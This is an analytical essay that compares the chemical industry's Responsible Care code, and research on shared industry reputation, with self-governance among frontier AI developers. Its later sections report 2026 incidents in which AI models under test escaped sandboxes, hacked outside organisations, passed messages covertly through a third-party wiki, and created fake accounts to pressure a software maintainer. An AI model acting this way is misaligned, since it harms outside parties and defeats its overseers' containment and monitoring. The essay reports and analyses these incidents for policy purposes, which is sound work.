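# What chemical industry certification and shared reputation teach about self-governance by frontier AI developers

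## Responsible Care and why it is compared with AI self-governance

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental code. Canadian producers launched it in 1985, shortly after the Bhopal disaster, and the main US trade association adopted it at the end of the decade. According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, companies in 73 countries now practise it, including 96 of the 100 largest chemical producers. American members graded their own compliance for more than ten years, but from 2005 they had to use outside auditors. US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not the owner has signed the code, so economists could compare members with other chemical companies before and after audits became mandatory. This makes Responsible Care one of the better-documented attempts by an industry to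 police itself. Moritz von Knebel reviews its history in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* to draw lessons for AI standards.

Self-regulation means rules that firms in an industry set and apply to themselves, usually through an association. It normally supplements government regulation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe the usual motive. The public blames the whole industry for the conduct of a few bad performers, which can lead to new laws for every firm, so the firms organize to prevent this. A trade association is an unusual enforcer because it is a non-profit group of competitors funded by its members' dues. Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that a member who dislikes the pressure can quit and still enjoy much of what the association's lobbying wins for the industry.

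### Bhopal and the Canadian start

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas. The gas reached more than 500,000 people and killed an estimated 8,000 within two weeks, according to the Canadian chemical industry association. The following year, a leak at the company's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, made it hard for Americans to think of such accidents as a problem only for other countries.

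The idea behind Responsible Care is older than the disaster. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace it to 1979, when the Canadian producers' association wrote a non-binding, one-page statement of good intentions. Dow's Canadian subsidiary had reason to want more than that, because running its own plants well did little for its reputation beyond the neighbourhood. In the early 1980s it measured public opinion at various distances from its plants and found that people within six kilometres had views about Dow in particular, while people further away judged Dow by their opinion of chemical companies in general.

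A dozen companies signed the commitment in 1983. When the association then asked the senior executives of all its members to sign, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a court would use the text to judge whether the company had taken due care. The Bhopal disaster led the association's board to call a special meeting, where it voted unanimously to make the commitment, voluntary until then, a condition of membership. By the association's own account, 96 per cent of members had already signed. Six task forces of company experts then wrote a code for each stage of a chemical's life and sent repeated drafts to a panel of twelve outsiders that included environmental and labour advocates.

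### Adoption in the United States

Members of the US association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), had watched favourable opinion of their industry fall from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. They were also openly worried about regulation. The association's *Expanded Public Outreach Program on Responsible Care* (1990), which the board approved that November, reports that the share of Americans who thought the industry under-regulated rose from 57 per cent in 1980 to 68 per cent in 1988 and 74 per cent by October 1990. The paper sets out a publicity campaign costing about $10 million a year and lists "a slowing in public desire for regulation" among its measures of success. It also states that public opinion will move only if the industry's performance improves in ways the public can see, so it would be unfair to call the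 whole programme advertising. But from the start Responsible Care was meant both to make plants cleaner and safer and to improve the industry's reputation, and a company could want the second much more than the first.

Sources date the American start to 1988, 1989 or 1990. The best evidence for 1988 is the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1990-1991 Directory* (1990), which records that the board approved the initiative in September 1988 and that members changed the bylaws on 30 October 1988 to make participation an obligation. King and Lenox put the programme's creation in October 1989, and Nash places the vote on the membership condition in 1989 too. The directory is probably right, because it was written much closer to the event. The 1990 date refers to the public launch, which the association timed for just before Earth Day in April, and to the spread of the codes. The *Pollution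 Prevention* (1990) code is dated 6 April 1990, and by November the board had approved four of the eventual six codes. For roughly the first year and a half, American companies had promised to follow a programme whose detailed content was still being drafted.

### What the codes asked for

Every Responsible Care member signs ten guiding principles. These are broad pledges, such as giving health, safety and the environment priority in planning new products and processes, reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public, and working with government on responsible laws. Under these principles, the original American programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and accidental releases), distribution, employee health and safety,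 and product stewardship, which extends a firm's responsibility to what its suppliers and customers do with its chemicals.

Many of these practices set specific procedures. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Responsible Care®* requires each facility that handles hazardous materials to have a written emergency plan and to test it with an exercise at least once a year. Companies must review the safety of a new or modified facility before starting it up, and investigate every incident that caused or could have caused a fire, an explosion or a release.

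The codes are much looser about results. A plant needs "sufficient" layers of protection against a catastrophe, and a shipper must take measures "appropriate to the risk level", but the company decides what is sufficient or appropriate. King and Lenox describe the codes as setting standards for inputs and none for outputs. Their example is the pollution prevention code, which requires an ongoing reduction of wastes and releases but doesn't specify an amount, so a firm might comply by redesigning its production process, phasing out a solvent, or using less paper in its offices.

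The association made the pollution code loose on purpose. In questions and answers attached to the code, it explains that leaving decisions to companies is how the code avoids putting some members at a competitive disadvantage. Each company chooses its own priorities, decides how broad they are and moves at its own pace. There is a reasonable case for this, since members ranged from giants to small specialist producers and started from very different places. Von Knebel quotes a further argument from the Canadian experience, that industry may be reluctant to join at all if the first standards are too high, and that peer pressure and changes in company culture take time. The drawback is that nobody could tell from the code alone how much cleaner a member ought to be after five years.

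Each year, companies reported their progress on every practice to the ACC, on a form signed by the chief executive. The scale ran from 1, for no action, to 6, for a practice that was already in place and being reassessed. A high score meant that the company reported having a procedure in place.

Sanctions are penalties for breaking the code, such as publicity, a fine or expulsion. The bylaws required only that members make good-faith efforts. The ACC's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently acted against the code, but it had expelled no company on those grounds when King and Lenox wrote in 2000.

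### Two periods and one set of data

American companies in the programme assessed themselves until the early 2000s. From the mid-1990s they could also choose a review in which a team of industry managers and local people visited and asked about their procedures. In 2002 the ACC's board voted to overhaul the programme. Bulk Transporter's *ACC board votes to enhance Responsible Care* reported that the changes, starting in January 2003, would include mandatory third-party certification, in which an auditor outside both the firm and its association finds that the firm meets a standard. One reason for the overhaul was that the law had come to require most of what the programme did. Debra Phillips, who ran Responsible Care at the ACC, wrote in the trade magazine *Quality Digest* in 2006 that 87 per cent of the programme had gone beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002.

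Responsible Care certification did not officially launch until 2005, and every member was due to finish its first round by the end of 2007, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The auditors checked whether a company's management system had the required procedures, rather than how much the company polluted. Certification therefore brought in an independent examiner, but the standard was still largely about procedure.

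Any claim that Responsible Care worked or failed needs to specify the period. King and Lenox used emissions data from 1990 to 1996. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. The code had no compulsory outside checks in either period, so neither study could measure the effect of certification. Vidovic and colleagues cover 1995 to 2010 and compare the years before 2005 with the years after. They had no membership lists for 2002 to 2004, so they assumed that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had remained members throughout.

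All three studies use the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the public US record of each plant's toxic emissions, which companies must by law report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The TRI is especially useful here because it is independent of the ACC. Non-members also report, which provides a comparison group, and a member can't improve its emissions figures by rating itself higher on the association's form.

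The TRI still has limits. A tonne of one chemical may do far more harm than a tonne of another, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger weighted emissions by toxicity. They also used only chemicals whose reporting rules had stayed the same since 1988. A plant that halves its production will look cleaner even if it has done nothing else to reduce pollution. Output data for individual plants aren't public, so they used the number of employees as a proxy, which they call imperfect. Companies do report a "production ratio" meant to show the yearly change in output, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found it close to useless because a drop of a fifth might be reported as 0.8, 8 or 80. The inventory also covers only toxic releases. Nash notes that the parts of Responsible Care companies seemed to adopt most consistently, dealing with neighbours and checking distributors, don't appear in emissions data, so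 a poor result on the TRI is strong evidence about pollution but rather weak evidence about the rest of the programme.

### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The comparison with the chemical industry has become pressing because a serious incident at OpenAI in 2026 was followed by industry safety pledges and plans for an industry standards body. Chemical companies went through a similar sequence after 1984, and what happened later in their case is also on record.

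The ACC had about 180 member companies in 1990, while only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI. Nash's account of which industries adopt codes only partly fits AI. Codes tend to appear where a few very large firms dominate, as they do in AI, because much of the industry's reputation depends on those firms and they can afford to write the rules. But codes also tend to appear among makers of commodities, whose products reach the public only after other firms have processed them, so people don't associate the products with a particular company. The leading AI developers sell chatbots to the public under their own brand names.

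Von Knebel argues that Responsible Care succeeded by recruiting a large majority of firms, but that because there are so few AI companies, it may make more sense to concentrate on the few most influential laboratories, ideally with an especially careful one setting an example. Liability for harm might also influence AI companies more than it did chemical companies. The case study's argument for adopting AI standards early, even if the specifics later prove inadequate, is more doubtful. Von Knebel is encouraged that a weak chemical code could grow stricter over time. Yet the ACC took about sixteen years to get from its bylaw to compulsory certification, and the case study quotes an ACC official admitting that the association let the programme go stale in the late 1990s. Von Knebel also warns that standards become outdated sooner when the technology moves faster, and that weak ones can create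 a false sense of security. Because an AI model can be out of date within months, an early and weak standard would need some way of forcing its own revision, which the 1988 chemical code lacked.

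## How one firm's accident lowers trust in a whole industry

Chemical companies adopted Responsible Care largely because accidents at other companies' plants were hurting them. An accident at one firm gives outsiders new information about how dangerous the work is. Few outsiders can see how well the other firms run their plants, so they lower their opinion of all the firms. Regulators, insurers and customers then act on that lower opinion. This is a spillover, in which one firm's conduct changes how people judge or treat another firm.

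Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give three reasons why outsiders judge firms in an industry as a group. The firms tend to use similar technology and management practices, so people assume that one firm's conduct is typical of the rest. Outsiders also lack the specialist knowledge to compare firms, or would have to spend too much to get it. And people remember extreme events best, so the worst firm affects the industry's image more than its size would justify. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 per cent.

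In the chemical industry's own polls, favourable opinion of the industry more than halved between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 per cent, King and Lenox report. These figures can't show how much Bhopal contributed, because the decade had other well-publicized accidents and the figures cover only its start and end. Dow Canada's survey tells us more about the mechanism, because it compared people at different distances from the same plants. Only those living near the plants judged Dow separately from the industry. Outsiders could also blame the industry for mistakes by companies that didn't belong to it. Moffet and colleagues quote Jean Bélanger, who headed the Canadian producers' association, complaining that if a paint or plating company mishandled a chemical, the next day's headlines would blame "chemicals", and so his members too.

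People sometimes treat all the firms in an industry alike because they cannot tell them apart. The US government could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives this example and also quotes a 1985 trade-press report that, after Bhopal, underwriters were ready to refuse anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public. Customers can react just as broadly. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the scandal over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests cut the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6 per cent and lowered what buyers would pay for one of their cars by an average of $2,057.

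Share prices allow a sharper test than polls, because researchers can observe them in the days after each accident. Barnett and King collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000, each of which killed or injured someone, and left out Bhopal as too extreme. They then measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, departed over five days from what the wider market would predict. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the fall was about 1.1 per cent, roughly what the firms responsible for the accidents lost on average over the whole two decades. After Responsible Care began, the fall was negligible. The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least certain, since only about 4 per cent of the observations come from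 that period. The later improvement doesn't seem to come from fading memories of Bhopal, because the time since the disaster did not help to explain it. Accidents at member firms did less harm to other firms after the programme began, but membership gave a firm no extra protection against other firms' accidents.

### The reputation commons

King, Lenox and Barnett named this problem the "reputation commons" in a 2002 book chapter, and Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, restates the argument. A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and none can keep the others out of. Each boat keeps its whole catch but bears only part of the loss when the fish run out, so the boats take too many. Firms can damage their industry's reputation in the same way when outsiders cannot judge each firm separately. A firm that skimps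 on safety keeps all the money it saves, but if it has an accident, its competitors' reputations suffer too. A firm that spends heavily on safety pays the full cost but shares the credit with its competitors.

Lenox explains why a careful firm can rarely escape the loss of trust after a competitor's accident by publishing its own safety record. Outsiders can use the record to assess the firm, but without figures from its competitors, they can't tell whether its emissions are high or low for the industry. Activists may even target the firm that disclosed, because it is now the one they can scrutinize. Yue and Ingram add that activists sometimes deliberately target firms with high standards, expecting them to give in more easily.

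The careful firm usually can't sue either. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, call these spillovers "reputational externalities" and point out that courts typically offer no remedy when a group is very large or chooses its own members. When Enron's collapse brought down its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, the firm's other accountants brought no claim against the colleagues responsible. That leaves public regulation or policing by the group itself. Allenbach and Zeckhauser argue that if both are weak, the better members may prefer to leave, which further damages the reputation of those who stay.

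How much policing a group needs depends partly on whether outsiders judge it by its average member or its worst. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine producers, suggests that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that the worst firm determines the whole industry's reputation. If so, another million dollars spent on safety at Dow does little for the industry's reputation while a small producer remains careless. Dow would do better to spend the money helping that producer, or to press the industry association to discipline it.

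### How far an accident should change an outsider's mind

An invented example helps to separate a reasonable reaction from an excessive one. Suppose outsiders think the industry is in one of two conditions. If it is well controlled, each firm has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year. If it is poorly controlled, each firm has a 10 per cent chance. Outsiders are 80 per cent confident that the industry is well controlled and give the other 20 per cent to poor control. The risk they expect at a typical firm, B, is the weighted average:

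0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 0.8% + 2% = 2.8%

Now firm A has an accident. Outsiders can revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, which weighs each possibility by how likely it made the accident. Poor control accounts for 2 of the 2.8 percentage points of accident risk, so its probability rises from 20 per cent to 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 71 per cent. The expected risk at firm B becomes 0.29 × 1% + 0.71 × 10%, or about 7.4 per cent. A rational outsider now thinks firm B more than twice as dangerous as before, even though it has changed nothing.

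Suppose B can show a certificate that 90 per cent of firms would earn in a well-controlled industry and 30 per cent would earn in a poorly controlled one. When outsiders repeat the calculation with these pass rates, their estimate of B's risk falls to about 5.1 per cent, reversing about half of the increase caused by the accident. If nearly every firm would pass in either kind of industry, the certificate barely lowers that estimate.

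| What outsiders know | Chance that the industry is poorly controlled | Expected yearly risk at firm B |
|---|---|---|
| No accident yet | 20% | 2.8% |
| Firm A has had an accident | 71% | 7.4% |
| The same, and B passes a test with pass rates of 90% and 30% | 45% | 5.1% |
| The same, but B fails that test | 95% | 9.5% |
| The same, and B passes a test with pass rates of 99% and 97% | 71% | 7.4% |

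A certificate's value depends on how much more likely a careful firm is to pass the audit than a careless one. Anyone assessing an audit, whether of a chemical plant or an AI developer, should ask how large that difference is. Even a long, expensive and honest audit can be poor at telling careful firms from careless ones.

Barnett and King describe further conditions that must hold for membership of a scheme to signal quality. Joining must leave careful firms better off and careless firms worse off. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms, for instance by choosing whose products to buy. Responsible Care had no compulsory outside audit in the years they studied, so it is unsurprising that members got no extra protection from it.

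The example also shows why certificates don't fully solve the commons problem. Its outsiders are unsure only about the industry as a whole, so B's certificate lowers the expected risk at an uncertified firm, C, by exactly as much as it lowers B's. Real outsiders would also learn something about B in particular, but some of the benefit would still go to firms that had done nothing to earn it, which tempts them to free-ride.

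### Unfair generalisation and sound inference

The example assumes that the firms share one condition. If each firm is instead well or poorly controlled independently of the others, A's accident is evidence only about A. A's expected risk should then rise to 7.4 per cent while B's stays at 2.8 per cent, and an outsider who also trusts B less is generalising unfairly. But if A and B run the same process with the same hidden weakness, an outsider who leaves B at 2.8 per cent underestimates its risk. A spillover can therefore be either an error about a blameless firm or a sound inference from a shared technology. Most real cases will be a mixture, because firms share some causes of accidents but not others.

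Research on investors gives some support to both readings. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) describe investors who generalise from a guilty firm to others mainly by industry category, which may have little to do with what went wrong. *Toward An Input Based Perspective On Categorization* develops a different model for chemical accidents, in which investors mark down other firms according to how heavily they use the same input, and the effect is stronger if regulators had already imposed sanctions on that input. This is much closer to sound inference. Barnett and King's figures suggest that investors drew some distinctions of this sort, although an industry category is only a crude guide to which firms share a faulty process. Firms with a plant in the same narrow industry category as the accident did worse than other chemical firms, by about 0.9 percentage points in the simplest analysis and 0.6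 after allowing for other differences.

The two kinds of spillover need different remedies. A firm that suffers from an unfair generalisation has to show outsiders that it is different, and a certificate that careless firms can't get would help. A firm that shares the fault has to fix it, as its competitors probably do too, and giving it a reassuring certificate would only mislead people. The same disaster could cause both kinds of spillover. After Bhopal, an insurer who refused a harmless chemical business was generalising unfairly, but a family living beside another plant that stored large amounts of the same gas had good reason to worry.

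### Why firms improve, and why they advertise

Shared reputation gives an industry a motive to become safer. If the industry in the example has ten firms, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 65 per cent under poor control and about 10 per cent under good control. A company with a lot to lose from the next accident therefore gains by making its competitors safer, even when some of them contribute nothing. King and Lenox suggest that firms like Du Pont are large enough to benefit overall. According to Moffet and colleagues, Dow and its allies in Canada wanted to prevent a similar accident there as well as to repair the industry's image.

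Firms can also work directly on outsiders' beliefs, which is often cheaper. Suppose that before A's accident, a campaign of advertising and plant tours had raised outsiders' confidence that the industry was well controlled from 80 to 95 per cent, without making any plant safer. After the accident, the expected risk at B would be 4.1 per cent, a better result for B than it got from the certificate with the large gap in pass rates. But the campaign does nothing to prevent another accident, and a second one, at a third firm, would raise the figure to 8.6 per cent.

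King and Lenox describe how a common code might serve the same purpose by acting as a "smoke screen". Without a code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once all the firms have signed the same code, they look alike. Membership then acts as insurance, because after an accident a company can cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This protection lasts only while outsiders find it very hard to measure how members actually perform.

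Some outreach informs the public rather than misleading it. Barnett and King think communication is the most likely reason members' accidents came to do less harm to other firms, though they did not measure communication directly. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association upgraded a centre that put emergency crews in touch with chemical experts. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears, although he thought it ludicrous to expect industry to be safe all the time. He had learned something true about the plant, so he would have learned less from an accident there. Similarly, according to psychological research that Barnett and King cite, a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small incident at a nuclear waste store may cause a great deal if people take it as a sign of worse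 to come.

The same calming effect is a problem if the plants are no safer than before. Fear of spillovers helps push an industry to improve, so a programme that reassures investors and neighbours without reducing the danger also weakens the case for spending money on safety. A company has much more reason to reduce its accidents and emissions if it expects outsiders to look them up than if it expects them to check only whether it has signed a code.

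## Did one AI developer's incident damage trust in the others?

Chemical companies shared a reputation because outsiders could not tell careful firms from careless ones. If frontier AI developers are in the same position, a serious incident at one of them should lower trust in the rest. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There is little sign that this incident by itself reduced public trust in OpenAI's competitors, though the evidence is too poor to rule it out. Its effect is hard to isolate mainly because Anthropic disclosed similar incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI did. Governments extended their inquiries beyond OpenAI, but mostly to Anthropic, which had given them separate grounds.

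### The break-in and what came out afterwards

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had relaxed their usual safeguards but meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and searched for the answers to the test. Over several days they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, another AI company, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says none of this affected its own customers' data.

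Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own models. OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, its staff made the connection the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added in an update that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. The harm was far less than Bhopal's, and some specialists thought the alarm excessive. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a Georgetown University researcher who said of the four accounts that the front door "was left open". OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings on the models' behaviour the same day.

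More incidents became public in September, and OpenAI was not always the first to disclose them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 7 September that the company had kept quiet for weeks about an earlier episode, in which its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had passed messages to each other through someone else's site. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as a matter for research publications, but had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security incident. On 24 September, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described outside researchers' evidence of undisclosed attacks on targets including Australian government sites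 and the University of New Mexico.

OpenAI published an update on its own wider review the next day. It had by then notified dozens of outside parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases its agents had bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, and in others they had posted material on other people's sites. They had also sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and OpenAI had to remove user images from hosting sites. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations by 26 September. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI still had about 50 petabytes of data to analyse, but that the Hugging Face incident remained the worst it had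 found.

Anyone who thought worse of AI companies in the autumn than in the spring had therefore heard a long series of revelations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the July break-in, even on trust in OpenAI.

### Anthropic's own incidents

Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and found that they had. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that on 30 July the company said models under test had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, places the break-ins between April and July, attributes them to misconfigured test environments, and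 says Anthropic temporarily halted training.

Five days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, said it had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported this alongside similar findings from a second tester. In one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had allowed internet access and had not turned on the model's cyber safeguards.

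The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that no harm had resulted. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

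The incidents at the two companies had much in common. Both companies had deliberately relaxed their models' safeguards to see what the models could do, and experts interviewed for Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traced both sets of break-ins to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. A reader who learned of OpenAI's break-in on 21 July would have been right to immediately trust Anthropic less. As in the earlier belief-updating example, the first accident made it more likely that the whole industry was poorly controlled, and Anthropic's search found further evidence of this.

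But Anthropic's disclosure also undermines the test, because from 30 July a person who lost trust in Anthropic might have been reacting to OpenAI's incident, to Anthropic's, or to both. Only the nine days between the two announcements avoid this problem, and none of the dated polls discussed below was conducted then. OpenAI's break-in did hurt Anthropic in one sense, by prompting the search that uncovered Anthropic's failures, but that is different from the public blaming an innocent company.

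### Public opinion before and after July

Americans already distrusted AI companies before the break-in. *AI Trust Report 2026*, from the polling firm Morning Consult, ranked AI tenth for distrust among 198 categories, after adjusting for how familiar people were with each category (Laughlin, 2026). Trust had peaked in October 2025 and then weakened. The report came out in May, more than two months before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the incident.

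Two sets of poll findings published in August can be mistaken for reactions to the summer's news because the polling is older. A Pew Research Center poll published on 18 August found 52 per cent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Pew had questioned its 3,488 respondents in June, as Tangermann (2026) notes in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*. Many of them were worried about work, since 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades and only 5 per cent expected it to add any. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), published on 19 August, describes AI companies and their leaders as disliked, but it draws on battleground-district polling with results dated 1 July.

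The best before-and-after figures come from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), a survey from 1 to 5 October. It found 46 per cent of Americans favourable to AI and 45 per cent unfavourable. A month earlier the split had been 42 to 51. For two groups, Navigator Research also compares these results with December 2025, using net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share:

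| Group | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |

A temporary shock during the summer would produce a pattern like this, but so would several other things. Leading figures in AI spent September calling for a slowdown and warning of the technology's dangers, which could have lowered opinion even without the Hugging Face break-in. President Trump then held a summit with technology companies around the end of September, only days before the October interviews began, which might explain why opinion recovered among Republicans in particular. The timing of the recovery also fits poorly with the idea that the incidents drove opinion, because the October interviews began within a week of OpenAI's wider review. The question was about AI in general, so even if the break-in caused the whole September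 dip, the figures couldn't show whether people blamed Anthropic or Google for what OpenAI's models had done.

Ratings of individual executives are better, though still indirect, evidence of whether the public blamed OpenAI in particular for the Hugging Face break-in. In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, more than three in four did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI. About 70 per cent distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman, and about as many distrusted Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). If young people had blamed OpenAI in particular, Altman would probably have been the least trusted of the three. He was rated slightly better than Amodei and no worse than Zuckerberg, whose company was not involved.

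But there is no earlier reading of the same question, so we can't tell whether distrust of Amodei rose after July. In Navigator's October survey of all adults, 83 per cent were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65 per cent with Altman. Among the minority who had an opinion, about two-thirds were unfavourable to Amodei and slightly fewer to Altman. So the young people who told Generation Lab that they distrusted Amodei were probably, in large part, giving their opinion of AI bosses in general. This suggests a shared reputation, but one that could easily have existed before July.

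Politics had also been changing how people saw particular companies. Axios (2026) reported from its annual Harris poll that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap had reached 12 points by May 2026. A company's rating can therefore change a lot for reasons unrelated to its safety record.

Commentators have been more confident than these data justify. Trent (2026) argues in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* that the public treats AI as a single category, so one laboratory's failure counts against them all. He may well be right, but his evidence is mostly that trust is low, such as the finding that about 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops. Low trust after an incident is evidence of spillover only if trust in the other companies was higher before it.

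### Which companies governments pursued

Some American politicians addressed OpenAI alone. Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company on 10 August with questions about the incidents. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that state attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI covering the kinds of decision that led to the break-in, such as how to supervise an untested model. Those commitments bound only OpenAI, so it alone would be responsible for any breach.

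A week after Casar's letter, Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI his own questions and cited its conduct as proof of the need for mandatory independent audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. Such a law would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so one firm's failure became an argument for regulating all of them. King and Lenox describe this threat of regulation as the usual reason for an industry to regulate itself.

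The most prominent action against OpenAI alone concerns harm to ChatGPT users, not the Hugging Face break-in. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued the company, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. Florida had already sued in June, before the break-in. The lawsuits show that officials can single out one developer over harm to the users of its product, but they are not evidence of how officials responded to the break-in.

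Two other authorities looked beyond OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so spillover isn't needed to explain why either authority chose them. After Bhopal, some insurers refused to cover almost anything connected with chemicals, whereas the Commission was apparently targeting the two developers that had reported break-ins.

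The best candidate for a regulatory spillover is the FTC's later demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. If some of those companies had no incident of their own, OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures had brought them unwanted attention. But the agency was using a general power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, and it may have had separate reasons in each case.

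Anthropic's trouble with the government began before OpenAI's incident in July. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its Fable model from public release over cybersecurity concerns, and the two sides took two weeks to reach an agreement, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Someone who looked only at the autumn's inquiries might blame the July break-in for official suspicion that already existed.

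New legislation would be the broadest spillover. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Democrats planned many AI bills for the Congress due to sit in January 2027. But its account of the political mood begins with data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local measures in November. The safety incidents are one of several reasons for lawmakers to act, and nobody has worked out how much they contributed.

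### Markets and customers

Barnett and King could measure spillovers among chemical firms because hundreds of them had share prices. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had no share price and was still preparing its first public sale of shares in November 2026. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are listed, but they make money from so many other things that a modest loss of confidence in their AI safety would be hard to detect in their share prices. No event study of the July break-in has measured its effect on other developers.

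Technology shares fell sharply later in the year, but the fall should not be attributed to the Hugging Face incident. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, lost 13 per cent in one week in November. Pandey connects that loss with the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after reports about his links to a suspected Chinese spy. She also reports that Anthropic's projected valuation had dropped to roughly $600 billion below what investors had envisioned some months earlier, but she discusses this alongside doubts about whether the industry's spending will pay off.

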